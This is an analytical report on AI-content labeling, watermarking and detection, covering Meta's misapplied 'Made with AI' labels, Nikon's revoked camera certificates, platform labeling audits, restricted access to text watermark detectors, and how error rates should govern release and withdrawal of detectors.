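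The software may have read these files correctly, since an edited photograph can carry an accurate record that an AI tool was involved. The mistake was to label the photographs "Made with AI", which the record wasn't enough to justify, so a more accurate detector would not have helped the photographers. Students who use Claude to translate their own essays face the same problem.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content that AI made or edited. It did not announce that it was withdrawing the old labels, but its *Labeling AI Content* (2025) says the labels it began adding in May 2024 "are now displayed as 'AI Info'", which suggests that it renamed those already on people's pictures. The change removed the false statement but left a lightly edited photograph with the same label as a wholly generated one. *Labeling AI Content* doesn't say how many labels had been misleading.

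Viewers can click the new "AI info" label to learn more, but according to the same report they rarely do. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed the label more than 380 billion times and recorded about 26 million actions on it, such as clicks. Instagram displayed it over a trillion times and recorded about 60 million actions. That is roughly one action per 15,000 views on each service.

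The problem returned in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026). Users reported that Instagram put AI labels on photographs after they had removed the background with the design tool Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unlabeled. These complaints don't show how often Instagram makes such errors.

Such errors will soon do creators more harm. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta is putting more responsibility on creators to label their own AI content, and will restrict how far Instagram and Facebook recommend realistic AI content whose makers don't disclose it. Creators will be able to appeal a wrong detection (Puri, 2026, *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*). This is an improvement, since in March *Governance of AI-Generated Content*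 (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal for human work mislabeled as AI.

### Nikon revokes its certificates

Camera makers use content credentials to show that a picture is a photograph rather than an AI-generated image. Nikon added them to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, for media organizations and others whose work depends on trust. Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

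The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one image. Horshack first used it to get a valid signature on a picture from a camera that had no signing certificate. He later generated an image of a pug flying an airplane, converted it into Nikon's raw file format, and used the same mode to have his Z6III sign it. This produced an exact digital copy of an AI image with a genuine Nikon signature, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

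Nikon suspended the service in early September. In its first notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon said only that it had identified "an issue", and gave no advice about pictures the camera had already signed. About two weeks later, it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told them that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

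Nikon's withdrawal was much more thorough than that of OpenAI, which took its classifier offline in 2023 and said nothing about past results. It also hurt honest photographers, whose genuine pictures lost their credentials along with the forgeries. But Nikon had little choice, since nobody could tell from a signature alone whether the camera had taken the picture.

Nikon couldn't make the revocation fully effective. Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The programs people used to verify credentials didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pug picture. When he turned that check on, the picture failed, as it should have. He asked the developers of one widely used program to make the check automatic. He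 thought Nikon itself had done everything it could.

### How much marked content do people see identified?

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how many image generators marked their output before the law required it. They chose 50 widely used systems and had each generate at least two pictures, one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files and the companies' documentation for marks.

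Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Google's Gemini using both. Marking was most common among companies that had built their own image model, at eight out of ten. Marks often disappeared when a company built a product on another company's model. Six products carried a watermark from an open-source library used in popular free models, but many others based on the same developers' models did not. The survey may have missed watermarks that had no public detector and that the company hadn't mentioned.

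Large generators were better at marking their output as AI-made by September 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists test files from Meta, CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway, all with some sign of AI in their metadata. But the pictures from Meta, Grok and Adobe had no SynthID watermark, so Google's system still covered only part of the market.

Tools for reading the marks were less advanced. Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for detection tools from thirteen companies in August 2026, soon after California began requiring large providers to offer a detector. It chose companies with enough traffic to fall under the California law (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Indicator found detectors for only six of them and fooled all but one. Meta and TikTok had also introduced detectors by then, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a European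 Broadcasting Union publication.

Most people never use a detector, so they depend on platforms to read the marks for them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found nine platforms that said they did this, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. But when The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, all eight removed the mark. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and viewers had to open the description to see this. The AI Incident Database has a copy of the newspaper's report.

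Indicator ran larger tests on five platforms. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos, and the platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labeled only content users had made with its own tool. Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The middle column of this table shows the results, taken from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The last column shows what they would mean if a fifth of the AI content on each platform came from generators that add no marks, and nobody labeled that fifth.

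| Platform | Test posts labeled, March 2026 | All AI posts labeled, if a fifth carry no mark |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 54% |
| Pinterest | 67% | 54% |
| YouTube | about 50% | about 40% |
| TikTok | about 33% | about 27% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 11% |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Many of the remaining failures came from companies using different kinds of metadata, not from difficulty detecting AI. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Meta recorded AI use in an older metadata field instead of a content credential. Instagram recognized some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet the Meta picture tested for *Drowning in AI Slop* six months later still had no credential.

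Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials but sometimes use them only internally. A developer can't make platforms disclose what they find, however good its watermark is.

The early release of image tools looks less successful in these audits than in the companies' own figures. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, but only selected testers could use its dedicated detector. Meta's trillion label views on Instagram show that labels reached people's screens, but the count includes labels on lightly edited photographs and leaves out every AI picture that Meta missed. Claire Wardle, who studies communication at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working". Indicator's method is a better measure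 because it starts with content known to be AI-made and counts how often an ordinary viewer would be told. A complete audit would also include ordinary and lightly edited photographs, since a platform could score 100% on Indicator's test by labeling everything.

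## Who should be allowed to run a detector?

By December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all watermarking at least some of the text their models generated, but none of them let the public test for the watermark. Watermarking text while withholding the detector has become the usual compromise. The EU's Code of Practice permits it, and users have less to fear from a watermark that few people can detect. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who designed the scheme that OpenAI never released, was "gratified" that the EU passed the law but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

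### Who has access now

Google introduced an early version of its SynthID Detector in May 2025 for journalists, media professionals and researchers. It opened the website to everyone on 7 October 2026. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) describes the site as a way to identify content from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

Opening SynthID Detector to everyone changed less than the long wait suggests, because the public could already check for Google's marks elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google's checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome were handling more than a million requests a day. The main gain was being able to check for several companies' marks in one place. Simons notes that the Gemini app recognizes only Google's marks, and OpenAI's page recognizes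 only OpenAI's.

The website accepts 20 file formats for images, video and audio, but no text (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Rijo doesn't say why. The most likely reason is that text watermarks are less reliable, which is also why the Code lets companies restrict text detectors.

Anthropic said in August that it would "soon" offer a way for other companies' software to check for Claude's watermark, according to Android Authority. The detector was still in private preview in early December. Anthropic accepts access requests from regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it, but only to check their own Claude output for legal compliance. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

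On 5 October, OpenAI began accepting applications from researchers and expert organizations to use its text detector, and it decides each one individually. It also offered its image classifier to researchers first, in May 2024, and opened a public page for checking images two years later.

| | Google's SynthID Detector | Anthropic's text detector | OpenAI's text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Text from Claude models that add the watermark | Text carrying OpenAI's watermark |
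| Who can use it | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Listed types of organization and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organizations |
| How to get access | Sign in | Fill in a request form | Apply for an individual decision |
| Announced next step | Reading Apple's marks | Wider access | Releasing the watermarking technology as open source |

### Why companies restrict text detectors

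One argument for keeping a detector secret is that public access could help people remove or forge a mark. Someone who rewrites a passage to hide its origin can't normally be sure that the mark is gone, but they could check with a detector. A forger could also use one to check whether a fake mark was convincing. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that researchers at ETH Zürich succeeded in about 80% of their attempts to forge text watermarks and 85% of their attempts to remove them.

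This argument is stronger for forgery than for removal. In OpenAI's own tests, its detector missed most passages after a quarter of the words had been changed, so a student willing to revise that much hardly needs a detector. Withholding the tool mostly stops people from finding the fewest changes that would avoid detection.

OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its text detector off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", as Rijo reported when the company announced the tool. At a million checks a day, about as many as Google receives for media, a public text detector with a 1% false positive rate could produce up to 10,000 wrong flags. OpenAI also says that views on the responsible use of text watermarks are still developing.

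People could also read too much into a correct result, since a mark doesn't show how much of the work a person did. The policy institute CEPA gives examples of an employer who decides an employee didn't write a report, a publisher who doubts an author's manuscript, and a recruiter who discounts a cover letter.

Restricting access prevents only some of these mistakes. Anthropic's rules would generally exclude a recruiter who wanted to check applicants' letters, but they allow educational organizations, and universities have already punished students based on weak evidence from classifiers. Eligibility depends on the type of organization, which is a poor guide to how carefully it will use the results.

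Privacy is a third concern, which Brookings lists among the practical problems of watermarking. Because a text watermark's key is secret, the person checking usually has to send the text to whoever holds the key. A teacher might upload a student's essay about a family illness, or an editor an unpublished manuscript. According to Rijo, Google deletes files uploaded to its SynthID website after returning a result, but keeps a digital fingerprint of each one for 24 hours.

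A public detector would probably lead more people to upload other people's writing, but a university with access to a restricted one could still upload its students' work. Privacy is therefore a better reason to let people run detectors on their own computers than to restrict who can use them.

Marks can also expose people if they contain personal details. Masnick describes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software, which supports content credentials, asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If those details ended up in the file's credential, anyone who could read it might identify her, even though she had not used AI.

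Neither company's text watermark should create this risk. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

### What people lose when detectors are closed

An accused person may be unable to test the evidence. When Turnitin flagged Orion Newby's history paper, he could run it through two other detectors. A student accused because of Claude's watermark has no second detector. The university can request access to the existing one, but individual students aren't eligible. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Stellman (2026) complains that most people can't check for the watermark either, and explains why AI companies guard their detectors and keys. The article includes a small interactive program that shows how detection works but can't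 test real Claude output.

The student would gain more from testing other texts than from repeating the university's check, because the same detector should give the same answer for the same text. Testing an earlier draft might show that the mark appeared only after Claude translated the essay. If the detector flagged an essay the student wrote before Claude existed, that would be good evidence that it makes mistakes on their writing. In a fair hearing, the student could choose some of the texts to test.

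An open detector would also help people avoid accusations. A press officer who had Claude proofread a statement could check it for a detectable mark before sending it out. However, someone trying to pass off an AI-written statement as their own could run the same check.

Closed detectors also make it hard for outsiders to verify a company's claims. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July that Meta's checker for images from its Muse Image models missed fakes after they were cropped. Reporters could discover this because they could use the tool. The detection rates for OpenAI's text watermark come from OpenAI's own tests, and Anthropic has published no detection rates for Claude's. OpenAI's decision to give researchers access first could lead to independent evidence, if they can run large tests and publish unfavorable results.

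OpenAI's planned open-source release would let outsiders add the watermark to text from their own models, using their own keys, and measure how often detection fails. This would test the method, but not the settings and cutoff that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

Researchers don't need a company's detector to test whether its model adds a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, 2024) tested for watermarks using only the models' public interfaces, and found no strong evidence of one in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro at the time. Such tests could help a regulator check whether a company is marking its text as promised, but they can't show whether a particular essay carries the mark.

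The broadest objection to closed detectors is that a mark does little for the public if hardly anyone can read it. Ball (2026), who writes about technical documentation, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, and describes a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. Google opened its detector two days after the article appeared, so the friend can now check many such images, but only if they already suspect them, and the objection still holds for text.

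Restricted access can still do the public some good. A fact-checker who finds Claude's watermark in a fake witness statement can tell thousands of readers, and researchers can estimate how much marked text appears on a website. These uses don't help a reader with an unfamiliar article or an employee facing dismissal, because newsrooms would rarely take up their cases.

### Designs between open and closed

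Companies already combine several ways of limiting what a detector reveals. Anthropic and OpenAI vet their users, which lets them exclude people who seem likely to misuse the tool and withdraw access later. But vetting also lets a developer choose who may examine its own product, and the developer could favor friendly researchers over critics. The Code's list of groups entitled to access limits this discretion in the EU, but someone still has to decide who counts as a verified expert.

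Google's website limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. This slows repeated attempts to defeat the watermark, but it also obstructs honest testing. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 unmarked files, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 of them, even if the detector makes no mistakes. At a hypothetical limit of 50 checks a day, that would take 60 days. Higher limits for approved auditors would solve this without opening bulk checks to everyone. OpenAI already lets software check images and audio for its marks.

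Google and OpenAI also **limit the detail** in their detectors' results. Google's website reports only whether it detected a watermark, although for video and audio it also identifies the marked segments. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a mark. Withholding a numerical score makes a detector less useful to someone trying to remove a watermark, because the score would show how close they were to succeeding.

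A yes-or-no answer hides how strong the evidence is. In the green-list test, *z* scores of 2.4 and 4.5 both count as detections at a 1% false positive rate. Unmarked text would reach the lower score by chance about once in 120 passages, and the higher one about once in 300,000. A disciplinary panel should treat these results very differently. The developer could leave scores out of routine answers but disclose them to both sides in a formal dispute.

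**Shared detectors** are in use for media but not for text. Google's website reads marks from four companies, so users do not have to try several tools, but anyone who checks an OpenAI picture there sends it to one of OpenAI's competitors. Signatories of the Code have until February 2027 to offer a shared detector or one of the Code's alternatives.

For text, a shared detector would also produce more false positives. If a service checked each passage for five companies' watermarks, with a 1% false positive rate for each and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 4.9% of unmarked passages. To keep the total at 1%, it would have to lower the rate for each test to about 0.2%. In the earlier example of a 200-token passage with 60% green tokens, this stricter cutoff would reduce the detection rate from about 70% to 48%. A shared detector could avoid some of this loss if the user specified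 which company's watermark to look for, but a teacher often doesn't know which chatbot a student used.

An **independent operator** could run a detector on behalf of one or more developers. None of the three companies' detectors works this way. A university and an accused student could both submit texts to the operator, which could run the tests, explain the scores and publish error rates. If it held the developers' keys, it could also keep the texts from them. But the developers would have to trust the operator with those keys, and a leak would let outsiders forge their marks. Someone would also have to pay for the service. An operator without the keys could instead pass requests to the developers. This would keep the keys safer and could conceal who was asking, but the developers would still see the text.

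An independent operator seems better for handling accusations than either a fully public detector or the present arrangement. It would give the accused the same evidence as the accuser without giving everyone unlimited checks. People who want to check their own writing before anyone accuses them could do so only if the operator also accepted requests from individuals.

**Public-key verification**, which content credentials already use for files, would remove the need to trust an operator, because anyone could check a signature but only the developer could make one. In plain text, the model would have to hide the signature in the words. In a simple version, the model would write a passage, and the software would sign a hash of it, then steer the model's word choices in the next passage to encode the signature. A reader's own computer could recover the signature and check it against the first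 passage, without sending the text to anyone.

A public-key signature would make forgery much harder. It would no longer match if someone changed the signed passage, whether to make it harmful or to correct a mistake, because changing one word changes the hash. A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, so even if every token could carry one bit, it would need 512 tokens, or about 380 words, in addition to the signed passage. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI instead use secret-key watermarks for text, which need less text and can survive some editing. Public-key verification would be better suited to proving that a long, unaltered statement came from a particular model than to checking a student's revised essay.

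## What should a tool have to show before release, and when should it be withdrawn?

A detector that only some people can run still needs to be accurate enough for what they do with the results. Developers and researchers have taken three positions on release: publish an imperfect tool early and learn from its use, withhold it until errors are rare, or give it to vetted users in stages. OpenAI has taken all three. It released a classifier in January 2023, was withholding a text watermark in August 2024, and had a text detector with restricted access in October 2026.

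### Three positions on release

The best argument for early release is that users will check texts the developer didn't think to test. Public access also lets critics look for faults, as Reuters did when it found that Meta's image checker missed cropped fakes. Teachers who can't get a developer's tool will often use another, which may be worse. The EU's Code of Practice leans toward early release for images, audio and video, since it requires public detectors without setting a maximum error rate.

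Ordinary users can't easily report the errors that matter most. A teacher who sees a student's work flagged doesn't know whether the flag is right, so feedback from teachers can show whether they like the tool but not how often it wrongly flags students. The student does know, but the flag gives the teacher a reason to doubt them. OpenAI collected feedback on its classifier for almost six months and published no new error rates.

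Those who would withhold a tool doubt that warnings work. In its case study for Partnership on AI, OpenAI concluded from the classifier that people may ignore a tool's stated limits. For example, Australian Catholic University reportedly relied on Turnitin's score alone, against Turnitin's advice. If users disregard warnings, the only protection left is a low error rate. But this position can justify waiting forever. When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it was still holding back its text watermark, it didn't say what error rate would be low enough.

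Anthropic and OpenAI now release their text detectors in stages, and the Code allows this until better methods exist. Researchers who get access first can test the detectors on texts whose origin they already know, so they can count the errors without any student being punished for a wrong flag.

A trial can also change the product. Testers of the first version of Google's portal could upload text as well as images, audio and video, according to the company's announcement, *SynthID Detector*. The version Google opened to everyone in October 2026 doesn't accept text, perhaps because the trial showed that text results weren't ready for the public.

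Staged release works less well when the stages depend on who the users are, since a university could use the same access for research or for punishing students. It would be safer to order the stages by use, allowing research first, then sorting items for human review, and finally accusations. Each stage also needs an end date, or staged release becomes another way of withholding the tool.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

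The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after the tool flags a text. Suppose a university considers a false accusation 20 times as harmful as a missed case of cheating. If *p* is the probability that AI wrote an essay, accusing the student has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − *p*), and doing nothing has an expected harm of *p*. Accusing is less harmful only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%.

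At a base rate of 10%, the odds that AI wrote an essay are 1 to 9 before anyone checks it. A flag multiplies those odds by the tool's detection rate divided by its false positive rate. This ratio must be at least 180 to reach the required odds of 20 to 1, so a tool that catches 80% of AI essays may wrongly flag at most 0.44% of the others.

More generally, if a wrong action costs *k* times as much as a miss, and *b*, *d* and *f* are again the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate, a flag justifies the action when

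*d* / *f* ≥ *k*(1 − *b*) / *b*.

The table gives the highest acceptable false positive rate for a tool with an 80% detection rate. The cost ratios are invented, and each institution would have to choose its own.

| Use, and cost of a wrong action relative to a miss | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting items for a person to review (equal) | 0.81% | 8.9% | 34% |
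| Putting a public label on a picture (5 times) | 0.16% | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Accusing a student (20 times) | 0.04% | 0.44% | 1.7% |
| Expelling a student (100 times) | 0.008% | 0.09% | 0.34% |

If 10% of essays are AI-generated, a tool with a 1% false positive rate fails the test for accusations. Even if it caught every AI essay, its detection rate would be only 100 times its false positive rate. OpenAI reports textGrain's results at a target false positive rate of 1%, which is reasonable for research but too lax for accusing people.

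A developer can often fix this by moving the cutoff. In the earlier green-list example, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced the detection rate for 200-token passages from about 70% to 40%. The ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate rose from about 70 to 400, which made a flag strong enough to support an accusation. The detector then missed more than half of the marked essays, but a detector can pass even if it misses most AI text. Pangram caught only about 20% of AI-written abstracts on Muse-Glimmer, yet its ratio was about 1,000 if its true false positive rate is the one in 5,000 that Nakajima and Mizuno measured.

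The tool with 80% detection and a 1% false positive rate may still be useful for sorting. Out of 1,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, it would flag about 89 for closer reading, 80 of them AI-written. A wrong flag would only add a few minutes of reading, provided the reader didn't treat the flag as evidence. That condition is hard to meet. The admissions officers described earlier gave lower scores to essays they only suspected were AI-written.

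A university could also use the same tool to start an inquiry that other evidence would settle. A flag raises the probability that the student used AI to about 90%. Suppose that 70% of students who used AI can't explain their essay in a conversation, compared with 10% of those who wrote their own. If a flagged student can't explain the essay, the odds rise sevenfold and the probability reaches 98%. If the student explains it well, the probability falls to about 75%, and the university should drop the case. This calculation assumes that the evidence from the conversation is independent of the flag.

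Universities seldom know their base rate, so a low estimate is the cautious choice. The formula also gives an average across all flagged passages, so a flag on a passage that barely crosses the cutoff deserves less confidence.

### What a stated rate of 1% can hide

These calculations are only as accurate as the false positive rate they use. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that the real false positive rates of text watermark detectors can be far higher than advertised, for two reasons.

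The first reason is that many schemes guarantee their false-positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, while a company normally picks one key and uses it for everything. In an example from the study, 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% of keys wrongly flag 10% of it. The average rate is 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%. A key could be bad, for example, because it happens to give high numbers to a stock phrase, which raises the score of everyone who uses that phrase.

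Dao and colleagues tested this on textGrain with 1,000 keys, using a detector they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report because the company's own isn't public. The average false positive rate stayed close to the 1% target, but some keys had rates well above it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these results whether the key it uses for ChatGPT is one of them.

The second problem affects detectors whose cutoff is based on a sample of unmarked text. The developer picks the score that only 1% of the sample exceeds. For a particular key, this gives a false positive rate of about 1% as long as the texts people later check resemble the sample. Dao and colleagues tested a detector of this kind for SynthID-Text, which they think is probably the version in use. On unmarked Python code, the false positive rate was above 1% for every key, and above 40% for the worst of 1,000 keys. At that rate,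 even a detector that caught every marked program would flag marked programs only 2.5 times as often as unmarked ones, a lower ratio than that of OpenAI's 2023 classifier.

That result is the worst case, and it doesn't show that Google or Anthropic wrongly flags 40% of human code. The companies haven't disclosed their exact detectors, and either could avoid the problem by choosing a separate cutoff for code or refusing to test code. But a programming student accused on the basis of a "1%" detector would have good reason to ask what kind of text the company used to set the cutoff.

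For schemes that guarantee an average false positive rate across keys, Dao and colleagues propose a much stricter cutoff. To keep errors within 1%, a developer could set the cutoff so that the average rate is 0.5% of 0.5%, or one in 40,000. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a false positive rate above 0.5%, since any more would push the average above one in 40,000. The chance of picking one of those keys, plus the false positive rate of any other key, is at most 1%.

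Dao and colleagues report only a small loss of detection for most watermarks, but the loss could be large for a weak one. In the green-list example, this cutoff would reduce detection from about 70% to 10% at 200 tokens, and from about 95% to 48% at 400. The correction also doesn't work for detectors that set their cutoff from examples. Dao and colleagues recommend abandoning those detectors where a false positive would do serious harm.

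### What a developer should provide before release

The first requirement is published error rates, because users need them for all the calculations above. The developer should report false positives separately by length, language, type of text and group of writers, and detection rates by length, type of text and amount of editing. One overall figure is not enough. For example, the detectors Liang and colleagues tested flagged so many more TOEFL essays than American ones that an average would not have described either group. For a watermark, the developer should measure the false positive rate with the key it actually uses.

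The tests also have to be large enough. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.44% takes about 680 human texts from each group, with no errors. If a detector made no mistakes on 91 TOEFL essays, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests. OpenAI's technical report on textGrain helped outside researchers find two weaknesses within about two months. Dao and colleagues found the problem with keys. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee showed that as a partly edited text gets longer, the chance that the detector described in the report will miss the watermark falls more slowly than it would with the best possible test. They also designed a test that matches the best possible rate using the same token scores.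 But a report doesn't replace access to the detector itself, and approved researchers need the right to publish unfavorable results without the company's consent.

A tool should also explain what each result means next to the result. In his study for the European Commission, Puccetti treats this as part of accessibility, which includes how easily people can interpret a detector's answer correctly. OpenAI's help page for images and audio is a good model. It explains that a negative result means only that the checker found no OpenAI signal in the file. It then lists reasons the checker could miss a file made with OpenAI's tools, such as an unsupported product, lost metadata or an audio clip that is too short. Anthropic likewise explains that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". A member of a disciplinary panel is more likely to read these explanations next to the result than in a help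 center article.

Some uses should be prohibited until the tool meets the standard for them. A developer could forbid users from punishing a student or rejecting a job applicant based on a result alone, and cut off access for any organization that does. This is stronger than Turnitin's advice against relying only on its score, because ignoring advice has no consequence. Developers can also build some limits into the software. If a company hasn't tested its detector on Czech, on code or on passages under 200 tokens, it can set the detector to return no result for them.

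Developers should give access to organizations that use results against people only if those organizations offer an appeal. Orion Newby's case shows the minimum an appeal should include. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear it, and the accused should see the evidence, including the score, the cutoff and the error rates for similar texts. The accused should also be able to have other writing tested. The developer can answer technical questions and rerun a test, but it can't decide whether a student is guilty.

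Finally, a developer has to keep measuring after release, because both human and AI writing change. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting classifiers whenever a new AI model is released. Dao and colleagues found that a cutoff could also fail on a later version of the dataset that supplied the sample, so watermark detectors need to be tested on fresh human text too. The Code already requires its signatories to test regularly, and they should also publish the results.

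### When to withdraw a tool

A developer that decides in advance what would make it suspend or withdraw a tool will find those triggers harder to ignore. The clearest trigger is a false positive rate above the published one. Suppose a company claims a rate of 0.1% and tests its detector every month on 10,000 new texts that it knows people wrote. It should expect about 10 wrong flags. If the claim were true, 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 tests, so the company should suspend the detector while it investigates any month with that many.

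A fall in the detection rate is less urgent because, although it makes a pass less informative, it doesn't put honest writers at greater risk. The developer can update its figures and warn users that the tool now misses more. It needs to act faster if a key leaks, or if organizations keep using results in forbidden ways even after it ends their access.

How much notice a developer should give before withdrawing a detector depends on the reason. A detector that wrongly flags people's work as AI-generated should go offline at once. A company closing an accurate detector to save money or replace it should announce the date months ahead, so that pending cases can finish. It should also keep the old version available for appeals, because a newer one might give a different result on an essay that the old one flagged.

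The developer should publicly explain what went wrong, when the problem began, which results it affects and what the new measurements show. OpenAI's 2023 notice included little of this information, while Nikon at least told registered users that their existing credentials no longer counted as proof.

Nikon could revoke its certificates, but changing a detector's software doesn't undo a grade or a rejected application. The developer should therefore contact every organization that had access and ask it to reopen decisions that depended on an affected result. How far back the review should go depends on the fault. If a key leaked in March, positive results on texts written before then may still be sound. If the cutoff was wrong from the start, all of the detector's flags are less reliable than people thought.

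Reopening old cases requires records. A university that acts on a result should keep the date, the detector's version, the score and the exact text checked. These records are better kept by the university than by the developer, because a developer's archive of suspected essays would create a privacy risk.

A developer can't fully withdraw a tool that people have downloaded, so a downloadable tool should meet a higher standard before release, and the developer should put a date on any accuracy claims. Old copies, like those of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, will remain available after the claims stop being true.

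### How four tools compare

The table applies these criteria to four tools. "None announced" refers to public terms, and private agreements with approved users may contain more.

| Criterion | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | Claude's watermark detector | OpenAI's textGrain detector | Google's SynthID Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 9% on a hard English set | Unpublished | 1% target; rate for the key in use unpublished | 0.1% in research on SynthID-O images; unpublished for the public site |
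| Detection rate | 26% on the same set | Unpublished | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, on psychology | Compared with other methods in research on images; unpublished for the public site |
| Results by length, language and group of writers | Warnings about short and non-English text; no figures by group | Warnings about short text; no figures | Figures by length; none announced by language or group | Research covers kinds of image alteration; writer groups don't apply |
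| Outside testing | Open to anyone | Researchers can request access; no results published | Researchers can apply; outsiders have tested a rebuilt version | Open to anyone, with a daily limit |
| Meaning of results | Five labels and a list of limits | Explained for positive and negative results | Reports only whether it finds OpenAI's mark | Reports whether it finds a mark from Google or a partner |
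| Barred uses | Advice only | Businesses may check only their own Claude output; no ban on disciplinary use announced | None announced | Bulk checks by software |
| Appeal for the accused | None | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Monitoring after release | No later figures published | Required by the Code; results unpublished | Required by the Code; results unpublished | Required by the Code; results unpublished |
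| Withdrawal | Taken offline with no advice on past results | Code requires a replacement or handover to authorities | Same Code rule | Same Code rule |

OpenAI's 2023 classifier did better than its successors on openness but much worse on accuracy. Its detection rate was only 2.9 times its false positive rate. If 10% of texts were AI-generated, it would have failed even the test for sorting, which requires a ratio of 9 when the two kinds of error are equally harmful. OpenAI could have learned just as much by giving the classifier to researchers who had texts of known origin, without offering it to teachers.

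At its 1% target, textGrain has a ratio of about 80 for 200-token passages and 95 for 400-token ones. These ratios are high enough to sort unedited prose or estimate how much marked text a website contains, but not to accuse a student at a 10% base rate. OpenAI's decision to start with researchers therefore fits the evidence. Rijo quotes the company's warning that strong results under ideal conditions do not "guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

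Claude's detector may be better or worse than textGrain, but Anthropic hasn't published its error rates, so universities can't calculate how likely a flag is to be correct. Although Anthropic explains what its results mean more fully than most developers do, this doesn't make up for the missing rates. Until it publishes them, a university should use the detector only for research or to prompt a conversation, even if Anthropic has approved the university's access.

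SynthID Detector has the strongest case for public release, since images carry a clearer signal and most people who check a picture aren't deciding whether to punish someone. If the public site matched the 0.1% false positive rate used in Google's research, it would need to catch only 18% of marked pictures to pass the test for accusations at a 10% base rate. Google would still have to publish the site's own results, because the rate used in its research may not hold for the pictures people upload. Dao and colleagues found that the worst key for Meta's Stable Signature, another image watermark, flagged more than 40% of unmarked web page screenshots.

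### Would strict criteria give companies an excuse to delay?

A company that doesn't want to release a detector could keep delaying by asking for more tests. OpenAI's two-year delay over its text watermark makes this a reasonable worry. Thorough testing would also be a large task. To show a false positive rate below 0.44% in each of the EU's 24 official languages at each of three text lengths, a developer would need about 49,000 human-written texts, and more if it also tested groups of writers separately.

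Most of these criteria require the developer to describe its detector honestly, not to have a good one. A company could release a tool now with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate if it published those figures and barred accusations based on a result alone. It could start with English prose and have the tool decline everything else. It would need a very low error rate only before allowing results to be used against people.

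Deadlines would make it harder for companies to disguise delay. The Code lets signatories restrict text detectors until better methods are established, but sets no date for reviewing the restriction. A regulator could require each company to publish its error rates every six months and state the error rate at which it would widen access. A company that kept restricting its detector after reaching that rate would then have to give another reason. Smaller developers could share a collection of human texts for testing, which would make their results comparable.

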